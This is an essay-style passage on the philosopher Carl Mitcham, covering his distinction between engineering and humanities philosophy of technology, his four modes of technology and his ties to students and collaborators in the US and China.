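# Carl Mitcham's influence on students and collaborators in philosophy of technology

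## Which of Mitcham's ideas did others take up?

Philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is, how people know it and make it, and how it affects human life and values. Philosophers wrote about tools and machines long before anyone treated the subject as a separate field. In the United States, the field gained a society and regular publications only in the later 1970s, and Carl Mitcham (born 1941) helped establish them.

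Mitcham took his first two degrees at the University of Colorado and his doctorate at Fordham University. He taught at Berea College and St. Catharine College in Kentucky, Polytechnic University in Brooklyn, Penn State and the Colorado School of Mines, and later became a visiting professor at Renmin University of China. With Robert Mackey he published an anthology, *Philosophy and Technology* (1972), and a bibliography of the field (1973). He also helped draw up the invitation list for a 1975 conference at the University of Delaware that led to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, and he became the society's first elected president, according to *Philosophy of Technology*, a history of the field by Paul Durbin (2006), who edited most of the society's publications. Some accounts date the society's founding to 1976, but Richard Deitrich (1995), a colleague at Penn State, dates it to 1978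 and Mitcham's presidency to 1981–83. Mitcham's main book is *Thinking Through Technology* (1994). He later edited the four-volume *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* (2005) and wrote *Steps toward a Philosophy of Engineering* (2020).

Other writers have borrowed chiefly from the 1994 book. Durbin (1998) wrote in *Philosophy of Technology in the Americas in the Last Twenty-Five Years* that nearly everyone regarded it as the benchmark for the North American field, and in his *Introduction* (2003) to a set of essays on another philosopher, he wrote that many people considered it the basic text. His account carries somewhat less weight because he was a friend of Mitcham's and had read the manuscript for the publisher. By 2006 Durbin was calling the book a premature attempt at synthesis that had not produced a new academic field and was too dense for beginners. Others mostly took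 up its vocabulary, which divides the field into two traditions and technology into four modes. Mitcham's conclusion that one of the traditions is more philosophical than the other has been less well received.

### Engineering and humanities philosophy of technology

Mitcham distinguishes two meanings of "philosophy of technology". It can mean a philosophy that technologists work out for themselves, which he calls engineering philosophy of technology, or an effort by humanities scholars to think about technology, which he calls humanities philosophy of technology. He avoided the word "humanistic" because most engineers care about human beings too, and many humanities scholars reject humanism as a philosophy.

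A year later, in *Notes Toward a Philosophy of Meta-Technology*, Mitcham (1995) sharpened the distinction so that it no longer depended on the author's profession. Engineering philosophy takes technical thought and action as the model for all human thought and action, and tries to explain everything else in technical terms. Humanities philosophy holds that the technical is only one dimension of human life, and tries to limit it.

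The sharper version fits Ernst Kapp (1808–1896) better, because he was not an engineer, though he is the first thinker Mitcham treats at length on the engineering side. Kapp took a doctorate in classical philology, came into conflict with the German authorities in the late 1840s, and spent about two decades in central Texas as a farmer and inventor. Back in Germany he wrote *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), the book that gave the field its name. Its central idea is "organ projection", which holds that people make tools in the likeness of their own organs, usually without noticing. A hook, for example, copies a bent finger, and a bowl copies the hollow of the hand. Kapp then treated the railway as an external circulatory system, the telegraph as an external nervous system, and even language and the state as extensions of mental life. Including language and the state makes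 him an engineering philosopher in Mitcham's sense, since he uses an account of tools to explain things that are not tools. Mitcham grants that the label does not fully cover Kapp, who also had a philosophy of the environment.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) belongs to the humanities side. Critics of engineering usually complain about particular results, such as weapons, pollution or ugly buildings. On the common reading that Mitcham (1998) sets out in *The Importance of Philosophy to Engineering*, Heidegger traced all these failures to an attitude that reduces nature to a stock of resources, which he called *Gestell*, or enframing. Engineers object to this claim because examining a machine could neither confirm nor refute it.

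Mitcham does not treat the two traditions as equals. He offers three arguments for putting the humanities first, which Durbin summarises:

- When German engineers set out to build a philosophy of their own, they had to turn to the traditional humanities, above all to ethics.
- The humanities take in more. They include views of history wider than a belief in progress; they pursue wisdom, which a tradition going back to Aristotle ranks above honour and pleasure; and they cover more of human life, since even good engineering needs social goals from outside engineering.
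- From Socrates to Herman Melville, writers have kept asking questions that a technical frame shuts out. A philosophy that merely extended technical attitudes would, Mitcham thinks, give up its claim to be philosophy.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the fact that engineers borrowed an ethics shows that they lacked one, not that the people they borrowed it from should have the final say. The third nearly assumes its conclusion, since an engineering philosopher would not accept that philosophy consists in resisting technical thinking. The point about goals is the strongest, because a method for finding the best means to an end does not supply the end.

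Larry Hickman, a follower of the American pragmatist John Dewey, disputes even that point. He defines technology very broadly, as the use of tools and thought to resolve problems, so deciding what to aim for can itself be technological. Mitcham had objected that if nearly all human activity is technical, the word "technology" becomes vacuous. According to Durbin, Hickman replied that Mitcham had missed a distinction between technical habits, which people follow routinely, and technological inquiry, which begins when those habits fail. Durbin, also a pragmatist, complains instead that Mitcham wrote almost nothing about politics. Anyone who hopes to use science against hunger and poverty will want to know what the humanities offer instead.

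Mitcham was less sure of his ranking than the book suggests. In the 1995 paper, he said that engineering philosophers had successfully countered the grand criticisms of Heidegger and others, and that two centuries of such criticism had barely affected the course of technology. He said he was drawn to both traditions, and he praised applied ethics but doubted it was enough.

### What the distinction leaves out

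The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, a standard reference article, is the clearest sign that the distinction caught on. It tells the history of the field in Mitcham's terms, grouping Heidegger, Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul, Hans Jonas and others under "humanities philosophy of technology". It credits him with the name and still recommends his book as an overview of that tradition.

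They do not accept Mitcham's other category, engineering philosophy of technology. They object that Mitcham's engineering philosophers are a handful of mostly isolated figures who share little except a lack of working contact with established branches of philosophy, and that it is unclear what questions are supposed to unite them. They propose analytic philosophy of technology as the real alternative to the humanities approach. This field has developed since the 1960s and directly studies the goals, concepts and methods of engineering practice. They see no significant historical or substantive connection between it and engineering philosophy as Mitcham describes it.

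The most damaging objection to the distinction seems to be that some work fits neither side. In 1990 Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, sorted the knowledge used in engineering design into six categories, among them fundamental design concepts, quantitative data and practical considerations. He was neither explaining the rest of life on the model of engineering nor judging engineering by outside standards. The same is largely true of Kristin Shrader-Frechette. As Durbin describes her work, she starts from methods that technical experts use, such as cost-benefit analysis, and tests them by the strictest standards of philosophy of science, though she also adds an ethical critique.

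Critics also faulted Mitcham for ignoring research on the social construction of technology, which consists of detailed historical and sociological studies of how particular technologies took the form they did. According to Durbin, Mitcham more or less conceded this and edited a volume on the subject in 1995.

Mitcham agrees with his critics that other philosophers have neglected engineering, and thinks he has done something about it. In the preface to the 1994 book, he says that the humanities tradition is the most philosophical one but has not paid sustained attention to engineering. He wrote the second half of the book, with its chapters on machines, technical knowledge and design, to supply what was missing. Elsewhere in the book he discusses Herbert Simon's work on the logic of design, one of the starting points of the analytic approach. Four years later he still described philosophers'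 efforts to understand technical work as "woefully insufficient". But he does not accept that close study of particular technologies could be the whole of the subject. In a statement that Durbin quotes, he says that reflection must begin with such study but that it does not exhaust the challenge.

That is a fair defence of the book, which contains a good deal of analysis of engineering, but it does not justify the twofold division. Mitcham counts analytic writers such as Friedrich Rapp as engineering philosophers, alongside Kapp, so the category covers people who were doing quite different things.

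### The four modes of technology

In the second half of the book, Mitcham divides technology, which he takes broadly as the making and using of artifacts, into four modes. Steve Keirl (2018) reconstructs his reasoning in *Mitcham's Fourth*. People have minds, act with their bodies, and live among things that exist independently of them, which gives technology as knowledge, as activity and as object. Because a mind wills as well as knows, Mitcham adds volition as the fourth mode. Durbin traces the scheme to earlier frameworks by Robert McGinn and Stephen Kline, and judges Mitcham's the most comprehensive of the three.

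Technology as object is the most familiar mode. Mitcham adopts Mumford's spectrum of clothes, utensils, structures, apparatus, utilities, tools, machines and automata, and adds things like musical instruments and toys. He also considers living artifacts. Deitrich mentions baked bread and engineered genes, and the puzzle of when an organism becomes an artifact. Large systems of people and machines do not count as objects in the primary sense.

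Mitcham divides technological knowledge into four grades, from least to most conceptual: bodily skills, which a person may have without being able to state them; rules of thumb and recipes; descriptive laws; and technological theories. His chapter on the subject argues against the view that technology is simply applied science.

In activity, people combine knowledge and will to make or use artifacts. Keirl lists Mitcham's kinds of activity: crafting, inventing, designing, manufacturing, working, operating and maintaining. Making and using things in turn changes people's thoughts and wishes.

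Volition is the mode that, in Mitcham's view, engineering does not address at all. It covers the aims and desires that lead people to make and use technology. Earlier thinkers had proposed many of these, such as the will to survive, to control, to be free, to be efficient, or to become a certain kind of person. Volition is also the hardest mode to study, because we can know our own intentions but have to infer other people's from their words and actions. Borrowing from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, Mitcham separates three meanings of "I will", which are that I desire something, I move my body to do it, or I consent to it.

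Mitcham gives particular attention to weakness of will, which he calls incontinence. Controlling a technology intelligently requires that people know what end it should serve, know in advance what using it will do, and act on both kinds of knowledge. Most discussion of responsible technology deals with the two kinds of knowledge, but Mitcham is interested in the person or society that has both and still does the wrong thing.

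A chatbot can show how the modes vary separately (the example is the present writer's, not Mitcham's). As object, it is a trained model stored on servers and the screen that displays its words; the nearest item on Mumford's spectrum is the automaton. The knowledge involved includes the statistical theory behind the training, engineers' rules of thumb about which data to keep, and a user's knack for wording a request. The activity includes designing, training and maintaining the system, and also typing a question into it. One company might run the system to cut its wage bill, a clerk there might use it only because the job requires it, and someone else might talk to it at night for companionship. The object and most of the knowledge are identical in all three cases, but people want different things from the system, and the clerk merely consents to using it. Incontinence, or weakness of will,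 is also easy to find. A student who knows that the point of an essay is to learn by writing it, and knows what will be lost if the chatbot writes it, may still have the chatbot do so.

Keirl, who works at Goldsmiths, University of London, builds an argument on the fourth mode, volition. He thinks that teaching in the school subject of design and technology concentrates on objects, knowledge and making and leaves volition out, and he wants to put it first. He argues that any theory of action has to deal with the will, and that pupils who learn only to make things and solve technical problems do not learn to examine their own choices as makers and users. In the classroom, this would mean weighing competing values in a design, thinking about its consequences for other people and the planet, and sometimes deciding not to design a thing in a particular way. Keirl's debt to Mitcham is clear, since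 the paper's title refers to him and its argument rests on his scheme. However, it is a short conference paper that is not based on a classroom trial, and Keirl says that volition remains at the margins of the curriculum, if it is there at all.

The four modes have also had critics. Durbin reports that some analytic philosophers thought the whole approach wrong-headed, and he himself doubts, more narrowly, whether the framework separates modern technology from modern science. A physics laboratory also has apparatus, skills, procedures and ambitions. This doubt matters if the modes are supposed to define technology, but much less to someone like Keirl, who uses them as a checklist of what a course might be neglecting.

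### "Duty plus respicere"

Mitcham describes engineers' responsibility as "duty plus *respicere*". The Latin verb means to look back at something or have regard for it, and the phrase means that engineers must take more into account as well as do their work well. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, which draws on an essay Mitcham published in 1987, explains why the second duty was added. A good artisan once had only to follow the traditions of the craft. As technical power grew, this stopped being enough, because what an engineer makes now affects many more people and things.

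The article's example is Thomas Edison, who built a vote-recording machine for a legislature, found that the legislature had no interest in it, and resolved never again to invent something without first asking what the world wanted. This is a rather weak illustration of ethics, because Edison learned to consult his customers, and a customer may want something that harms everyone else.

In his 1994 book, Mitcham recounts that in 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California fired three engineers who had criticised the safety of its planned automatic train control. Seven months later a train overran a station and injured five passengers. For the first time, professional engineering societies supported engineers' right to blow the whistle, and in 1978 the largest of them gave the three an award for service in the public interest. Mitcham sees the episode as part of a longer change. In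 the early 1900s people commonly assumed that an engineer's main obligation was to the employer. From the 1960s critics argued that it was to society as a whole, and engineering societies wrote codes that put public welfare first.

Hans Jonas asks for more than "duty plus *respicere*" in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), which Mitcham calls the most general treatment of the subject. Jonas holds that people's power to act now exceeds their power to foresee the results, and he wants them to consider the worst case before they begin any technological project. "Duty plus *respicere*" requires engineers to look further, but it doesn't specify which way to decide or when to stop looking. The *Responsibility* article ends on this last difficulty, noting that it is imprudent to give people more responsibility than they can carry but hard to determine in advance how much is too much.

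## How did he teach and bring people together at Penn State, in Colorado and in China?

Mitcham presented his division between engineering and humanities philosophy of technology to other university teachers in person as well as in print. In July 1994, the year *Thinking Through Technology* came out, he co-directed a summer institute for college and university teachers, where he built his overview of the field's literature around this division. He spent much of his career this way, running programmes, inviting visitors, editing volumes and introducing people to one another. The records show clearly who met whom, but contain much less about what anyone learned from him.

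### Penn State

At Penn State Mitcham directed the programme in science, technology and society studies (STS), an interdisciplinary field that examines how the three shape one another. The programme and the philosophy department ran the 1994 institute with money from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency. Mitcham directed the institute with Leonard Waks, of Temple University and Penn State. In *Rethinking Technology*, their report on the event, Waks and Mitcham (1995) say it hosted 24 scholars from the United States, including two from Puerto Rico, and six from Argentina, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands who found their own funding. Most were philosophers, but some came from engineering, history, English, art and political science.

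The first of the institute's three units covered the origins and literature of the field. Mitcham surveyed the literature under the two headings of his new book, and Joseph Kockelmans, a Penn State philosopher, followed with a close reading of Heidegger's essay on technology. Waks and Mitcham mention no comparable session on Kapp or any other engineering philosopher, so the institute seems to have favored the humanities side, as the book did.

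The next unit dealt with ethics and with technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects to guide policy. Deborah Johnson lectured on computer ethics, Fred Dretske on computers and human intelligence, and Robert Ginsberg on weapons of mass destruction. Two participants, David Strong and Barbara Allen, presented environmental ethics with Mitcham. Another, John Lizza, introduced biomedical ethics before the group went to hear two specialists at Georgetown University. In Washington they also visited the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, and the National Science Foundation, where Rachelle Hollander told them about grants for teaching and research in the field.

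In the final unit four well-known philosophers of technology presented their own research:

- Langdon Winner asked where in the design process citizens could intervene.
- Kristin Shrader-Frechette discussed what philosophers can do in environmental policy, from stating ethical principles to rebuilding research programmes.
- Albert Borgmann argued that "focal things and practices" keep people in touch with reality in a world full of media.
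- Don Ihde stressed the richness of experience that technology makes possible.

The directors had asked several of the lecturers to start with an "intellectual autobiography", a short account of how their lives had led them to the subject. Waks and Mitcham concluded from these accounts that American philosophy of technology had come out of the cultural crisis of the 1960s and had taken much from critics on the margins of academic life, such as Lewis Mumford, Ivan Illich and Paul Goodman. They thought the field therefore had a built-in aim of making philosophy a public force again. Not all the participants were comfortable with this. They discussed whether it was arrogant for philosophers to judge the technological order from posts in universities that were themselves part of it, and what place that left for technical workers, women, ethnic minorities and indigenous peoples.

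It is hard to say what the institute changed. Winner, Borgmann and Ihde already had their own theories, so their presence shows that Mitcham could bring them together, not that he influenced them. He is more likely to have influenced the participants. Waks and Mitcham were surprised by how many of them were already teaching courses in philosophy of technology or preparing to. This meant they could pass Mitcham's classification on to students, but also that many had come to the subject without him. The directors expected the institute to affect later teaching and scholarship, but they wrote this soon afterwards and about their own event.

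Illich (1926–2002) was also among the lecturers. He was an Austrian-born former priest who taught in Penn State's STS programme, and his *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) argues that tools and institutions begin to defeat their own purposes once they grow beyond a certain scale. In 2020 Michael Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and society, recorded a conversation with Mitcham about Illich. In his note to the recording, *Remembering Illich*, Sacasas calls Mitcham a close associate of Illich's going back to the 1970s. He adds that the conversation helps explain Illich's rather naive and ill-informed praise of China in *Tools for Conviviality*. Illich was fifteen years older and already famous in the 1970s, so Mitcham probably learned more from him than the other way round.

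### Colorado

Mitcham first went to the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university in Golden, as Hennebach Visiting Professor of Humanities in spring 1995. He later took a permanent post there, in 1999 according to Coursalytics' *Carl Mitcham*, a compiled profile, and eventually directed the Hennebach programme. Ralph Hennebach, a 1941 Mines graduate, had given the programme a large endowment. It pays for a regular series of visiting professors and supports the humanities across campus, according to Colorado School of Mines' *Carl Mitcham* (2014). Mitcham also co-directed a programme called Ethics Across Campus. Posts like these gave him a way to bring in people whom the ordinary engineering curriculum would not have required.

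He also taught at the University of Colorado in Boulder. The Center for Science and Technology Policy Research's *Carl Mitcham* lists his course there, a critical introduction to STS for graduate students taking a certificate in science and technology policy. The course raises the question of whether he taught or supervised Adam Briggle and Erik Fisher, who both took doctorates in environmental studies at Boulder in 2006 and later published on the ethics and policy of technology.

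The evidence that Mitcham taught Fisher is fairly good. Fisher's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the certificate, which he completed in 2005, so he may well have taken the course. In 2005–06 he also worked as a research assistant at the policy centre, where Mitcham was a faculty affiliate. They certainly collaborated. Fisher wrote an entry for Mitcham's 2005 encyclopedia, and the two published a paper with the engineer Roop Mahajan in 2006 on steering research from inside the laboratory, followed by an article on ethics and policy in 2012. But Fisher's list of degrees does not name a supervisor, and he did not need Mitcham to interest him in bringing the humanities to engineers, since he had been teaching in a humanities programme for Boulder's engineering students since 1995.

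The evidence for Briggle is weaker. The University of North Texas, where he later taught, describes his doctorate as having an emphasis on science and technology policy, the subject of the certificate. The CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, dates the doctorate to 2006. He and Mitcham were also both interested in the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. Mitcham (2006), in *In Qualified Praise of the Leon Kass Council On Bioethics*, argued that the council was distinctive, and Briggle published a book about it in 2010. Mitcham's article came out the year Briggle finished his doctorate, but the dates alone cannot show whether either man drew the other to the subject. Briggle probably encountered Mitcham's teaching at Boulder, but their shared department and interest do not show that Mitcham supervised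 him.

Qin Zhu took a first degree in materials engineering at Dalian University of Technology in China. He then came to Mines as a visiting graduate student in the ethics of technology and engineering in 2008–09, according to Colorado School of Mines' *Qin Zhu*. He later earned doctorates in philosophy of science and technology at Dalian and in engineering education at Purdue. He helped translate Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham's 2006 paper into Chinese, and in 2013 he and Mitcham published a paper with six others on teaching the ethics of nanotechnology. The visit and joint work are well documented but, as with Fisher and Briggle, they are not enough to call him Mitcham's student.

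### China

Mitcham's contact with Chinese philosophers began in 1992, when the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences invited him and Stephen Cutcliffe, of Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, to give a series of talks in Beijing on STS in the United States. One of the Chinese organisers was Li Bocong, described in a later handbook as the founding father of philosophy of engineering in China. Li spent 1994–95 at Lehigh as a visiting scholar, visited Penn State, and presented his ideas at a meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Technology. The connection relied on a small group of people, and Cutcliffe also gave the closing lecture at the 1994 institute.

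In a May 2025 interview, published as *The Chinese Context and Future Directions in Philosophy of Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Li said that Mitcham had given him copies of *Thinking Through Technology* and the 1972 anthology. He also said that Mitcham's history of the engineering and humanities traditions had significantly influenced Chinese scholars. Through that history, Li learned about Friedrich Dessauer, a German philosopher of technology. Li greatly admired Dessauer's proposal to add a critique of technological making to Immanuel Kant's critiques of pure reason, practical reason and judgment.

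Li did draw on Mitcham, but mostly for history. He had published a short book on the philosophy of making artificial things in 1988, four years before they met. He separates science, technology and engineering by their goals, which he takes to be discovery, invention and creation, and he counts planning, construction and use as parts of engineering alongside design. He replaces Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I create, therefore I am". He includes workers, managers and investors in the engineering community, and he wants all its members to share responsibility for harms such as pollution. Mitcham's "duty plus *respicere*", by contrast, puts the extra duty on engineers.

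Li also thinks his own language helped. The Chinese word for engineering, *gongcheng*, is close in meaning to "project", so a Chinese philosopher who hears it may picture the building of the Qinghai–Tibet railway, while an English-speaking philosopher who hears "engineering" may picture an engineering class.

Chinese scholars do not generally present their philosophy of engineering as an import. In *The Rise of Philosophy of Engineering in the East and West*, Li (2008) grants that philosophy of science and philosophy of technology began in the West, but holds that philosophy of engineering arose in both places at the same time. Mitcham agrees. In *What Western Philosophers of Technology Might Learn from Li Bocong's Philosophy of Engineering*, Wang and Mitcham (2024) describe a "parallel, independent emergence" of engineering as a subject in the two places. This account reduces Mitcham's own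 part, so it is more believable from him than from a rival. It also fits the institutional history. The Chinese Academy of Engineering has supported work on the subject since 2004, more than any other national academy has, according to Wang and Mitcham.

His co-author there, Nan Wang, had been a doctoral student of Li's and spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Mitcham in the United States. This is the clearest case of a young scholar coming to work with him, but they both describe Wang as the teacher. Mitcham does not know Chinese, so Wang "necessarily" mentored him in Chinese philosophy.

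Mitcham could find English-speaking readers for it. In 2011, as a member of a book series' editorial board, he proposed that the series publish Li's main book, which had come out in Chinese in 2002. The editors eventually chose selections from its more than 450 pages, Wang led the translation, and the English version appeared in 2021. Mitcham also co-edited *Philosophy of Engineering, East and West* with Li and two others, a volume of 30 contributions that grew out of a conference in Beijing. According to the bookseller Ellibs, it ends with two interviews with influential Chinese philosophers, both co-authored by Mitcham.

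Coursalytics dates his visiting professorship at Renmin University in Beijing from 2015, and Sacasas mentions him teaching a semester a year in China. South China University of Technology's *Professor Carl Mitcham Did a Report in Our School* (2016) describes a talk he gave that year on climate change and engineering ethics at the school of Marxism in Guangzhou. Chinese philosophy of technology developed partly within a Marxist subject called "dialectics of nature", which makes a school of Marxism a less surprising host. In 2020, listing Renmin's School of Philosophy as his affiliation, Mitcham introduced a journal's special theme, "Confucian Philosophy and Technology". The same issue carried an article by Zhu on Confucian moral imagination in engineering education. These lectures and introductions show that Chinese universities wanted to hear him, but they don't show that he changed anyone's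 mind.

During the 2019–20 academic year, Mitcham held a public conversation with Tom Wang, an associate professor of philosophy at Renmin. The record is a student's summary, Farooqui's *Philosophy, Ethics, and Technology*, so the wording may not be exactly Mitcham's. He traced his interest in technology to his childhood in Texas, where his father was a mechanical engineer and his uncle a farmer. His uncle once told him that his father's way of life was the future.

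The conversation then turned to global threats, which Mitcham divided into natural ones, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and human-made ones, such as nuclear disaster, pandemics and climate change. According to Farooqui, he did not trust people to manage them, said that democracy had failed to deal with them, and saw authoritarian regimes as the answer. His example was the United States, where he blamed popular "stupidity" and "ignorance" for the denial of climate change and evolution. The argument is poor as it stands, because one democracy's failure on climate change is not evidence that authoritarian governments do better, and unaccountable governments can also deny inconvenient facts.

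Mitcham also told the audience that he found Chinese civilisation deeper than American civilisation, and that people find it hard not to project their fantasies and fears onto other cultures. He could have asked whether his own view of China was such a projection, especially given Illich's mistakes about the country. Tom Wang placed Mitcham in the first generation of professors of philosophy of technology and credited him with bridging Western and Eastern understandings of technology. Since 2011, Wang had worked with Pak-Hang Wong on a Confucian philosophy of technology, which draws on a source other than Mitcham.

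Mitcham's later writing on China is more careful about democracy. Kazakova, Wang and Mitcham (2026), in *Perspectives on Modernization*, use Li's broad idea of engineering to interpret modernisation as "social engineering". They note that in the West the phrase suggests manipulation or totalitarian planning. They apply it to two kinds of work that a modernising country has to do together: building things like railways and data centres, and redesigning institutions such as schools, laws and welfare systems. They want citizens to take part as "co-engineers", and call for modernisation to be collaborative and democratic. This is hard to reconcile with the views Farooqui reported. Mitcham may have changed his mind, his co-authors may have written those passages, or the student may have simplified what he said.

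The article's weakness is that it does not name a Chinese project in which citizens had such a say. It calls its path "hypothetical", which is fair, but leaves open how closely the real China resembles the imagined one. A Chinese Ministry of Education project supported Kazakova's and Mitcham's work on the article. That support does not refute anything in the article, but it is a reason to want a fuller account of the drawbacks of state planning in China.

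The same journal issue opens with an editorial, *Technological Modernization in a Multipolar World*, in which Mitcham, Yan and Ye (2026) ask whether a country can adopt modern technology without the Western values that came with it. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Gemini to help draft it, partly because all three had articles in the issue and wanted a more neutral fourth perspective on the contributions. The editorial is therefore poor evidence of Mitcham's own phrasing. *What Went Wrong With the West* (2026), a collection edited by Levi Checketts, is about Mitcham's criticism of Western philosophy of technology. Its publisher says that it opens with an essay by Mitcham, includes work by young Chinese scholars, and treats Chinese philosophy of technology as a partner to Western philosophy of technology, not its subordinate.

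### The 2023 volume

The title of *Thinking through Science and Technology* (Rowman & Littlefield, 2023) plays on that of Mitcham's main book. Its editors, Miller, Jerónimo and Qin Zhu, teach in Texas, Lisbon and Virginia respectively. Zhu had earlier visited Mines. The book has twenty-seven chapters on philosophy, engineering, religion, STS and policy. The contributors include Borgmann, Andrew Feenberg, Mark Coeckelbergh, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Daniel Sarewitz. Briggle wrote on energy ethics, and J. Britt Holbrook wrote on the distinction between basic and applied science. Jean Robert and Sajay Samuel, who had both worked with Illich, wrote for the section on religion. Mitcham wrote the foreword and a chapter on political philosophy of technology after Leo Strauss.

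The editors acknowledge Mitcham as an inspiration for the essays, according to a *Choice* review quoted by the publisher. In endorsements, Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher at Warwick, writes that Mitcham's work and example provide the "intellectual platform" for the essays, and Pieter Vermaas, a philosopher at Delft, credits Mitcham with creating the core of philosophy of technology.

Publishers print endorsements like these to sell books. The editors of a tribute also tend to invite people who already think well of the person it honours, and those people may accept out of friendship. Borgmann and Feenberg were already known for their own theories. Mitcham wrote two of the pieces himself, so the book is not an independent assessment of his work.

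A chapter whose argument depended on his ideas would be much better evidence. The most likely candidate is Tong Li and Yongmou Liu's "The Development of the Philosophy of Engineering in China ..." (2023). It is the only chapter with his name in its title, and it shows that Chinese scholars think his work worth discussing at length in an account of their own field. However, the title of the preceding chapter, Nan Wang and Li Bocong's "Parallel Steps toward Philosophy of Engineering in China and West", suggests that neither side learned the field from the other.

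## What did Briggle, Holbrook and Frodeman do with his ideas?

Briggle and Holbrook, who both wrote chapters for the 2023 volume, had each already produced a book with Mitcham. So had Robert Frodeman, a philosopher who also has a master's degree in geology. By 2010 all three worked at the University of North Texas, and they published so much together that it is often hard to tell which idea came from whom. Mitcham's share of the ideas is easier to judge, and it is smaller than one might expect from the books he produced with them.

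### Adam Briggle

Research ethics usually means the rules for doing science properly, such as not inventing data and not mistreating the people or animals in an experiment. Briggle and Mitcham's *Ethics and Science: An Introduction* (2012) also covers broader questions. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, they ask whether corporations conduct honest research, who owns your genes, what climate science implies for policy and whether schools should teach intelligent design. They connect these questions by arguing that people are creating a new world through science, and that what kind of world it is will depend on what people think is good and right as well as on scientific knowledge. On this view, scientists who follow all the rules of research may still have to explain what their work is for.

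Mitcham had made much the same point about engineering in 1994, when he argued that even good technical work needs goals from outside it. His argument reappears in Briggle's work, but in a book the two wrote together.

*A Rich Bioethics* (2010), about the council that Leon Kass chaired, is a better test of Mitcham's influence because Briggle wrote it alone. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, Briggle's dissertation was also about the council, so Mitcham's 2006 article came too late to have started the research.

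Frodeman, Briggle and Holbrook (2012), in *Philosophy in the Age of Neoliberalism*, draw on the book to criticise mainstream bioethics. In 1979 the first US federal bioethics commission published the Belmont Report, which named three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Bioethicists turned these into an all-purpose method, principlism, which dominated federal commissions for nearly thirty years. Principlism is fast and doctors can use it, but it fixes the ends in advance and leaves only the means open to debate. It leaves no room for the view that a new technique amounts to playing God, or for discussion of what procreation means. Kass wanted to bring back those larger questions, and promised a "council on bioethics, not of bioethicists".

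The criticism has some force, but a government whose citizens disagree about the good life has a decent reason to look for principles most of them can accept. Mitcham and Kass both share Briggle's concern with ends, but Kass is the more likely source because the book is about him.

From 2006 to 2009, Briggle worked on social media and the good life at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The 2009 paper "Retail Sanity, Wholesale Madness" treats unsustainable living as a collective problem driven by human desires, and weighs virtue, regulation, price and innovation as possible solutions. The attention to desire recalls volition, the fourth of Mitcham's modes of technology, but many environmental writers blame desire without drawing on Mitcham.

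Briggle's *A Field Philosopher's Guide to Fracking* (2015) is further from Mitcham's ideas. It is about a dispute over fracking, which means cracking underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas, in Denton, the Texas city where the university is located. Briggle campaigned for a ban, which Denton's voters passed in 2014 and the state legislature overrode the following year. The book deals with politics, a subject Durbin had complained that Mitcham wrote almost nothing about.

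Briggle's chapter in the 2023 volume, "Irrational Energy Ethics", is about energy, as is his earlier book *Thinking through Climate Change* (2021). The book starts from an idea of its own, the paradox that energy is always changing and always the same, though its title sounds like a tribute to *Thinking Through Technology*. The University of North Texas lists six books by Briggle, the latest from 2024, and none is about AI.

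### J. Britt Holbrook

Holbrook, who took his doctorate at Emory University, inherited the *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* from Mitcham. According to Colorado School of Mines' *Research Products*, the first edition, published in 2005, has eight introductory essays and entries on particular sciences and technologies, approaches to ethics, how the two interact, and their historical and cultural settings. Most of the contributors were academics in the United States.

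Holbrook and Mitcham edited the second edition together and renamed it *Ethics, Science, Technology, and Engineering: A Global Resource* (2014, or 2015 on some lists). The first edition had treated engineering as one field among many, alongside archaeology and journalism. Adding it to the title fits Mitcham's long-standing complaint that philosophers neglected engineering. They probably chose the word "global" to address the obvious weakness of a reference work written mainly by Americans. Holbrook clearly drew on Mitcham's work here, but as an editor who helped to widen a design Mitcham had made.

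Holbrook's own research is about peer review, in which specialists judge grant applications. Since 1997 the US National Science Foundation has asked reviewers to consider a project's "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society, as well as its scientific merit. Many researchers resented this. Frodeman's group at North Texas, which included Holbrook, spent three years comparing how funding agencies handled such criteria, and met regularly with the agencies during that time.

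Holbrook and Frodeman concluded that resistance was a mistake, because researchers who refuse to account for their work invite stricter demands. In the 2012 paper, Frodeman and colleagues went further and argued that autonomy makes sense only in relation to accountability, so researchers should help define the measures that others will apply to them, and philosophers should treat "what counts as accountability?" as a philosophical question. This is sensible as a tactic but less convincing as a claim about autonomy, since an agency can listen to the philosophers and still choose its own measures.

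An applicant who has to think about people outside the laboratory is doing roughly what Mitcham's "duty plus *respicere*" requires of engineers. But the 2012 paper doesn't credit him with the idea and mentions him only as an editor of a handbook.

Holbrook and Mitcham come closest on basic and applied science. Holbrook's chapter in the 2023 volume, which Rowman & Littlefield list as "An Effective History of the Basic-Applied Distinction in 'Science' Policy", is about the usual division between research that seeks understanding and research that seeks a use. That division is harder to maintain when funders ask about the benefits of all research. In his 1994 book, Mitcham denied that technology is simply applied science. In 2012, Holbrook and his co-authors likewise rejected the idea that researchers first produce knowledge in isolation and other people later draw on it, as if from a reservoir.

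### Robert Frodeman

Frodeman was Mitcham's colleague and co-editor, and he already had a career when they began working together. He earned his doctorate in philosophy at Penn State in 1988, studying with Stanley Rosen and Alphonso Lingis, and advised the US Geological Survey on science policy from 1993 to 2001. He then spent 2001–02 at Mines as Hennebach visiting professor. Frodeman, Klein and Mitcham (2010), in *The Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity*, date their active collaboration from 2001.

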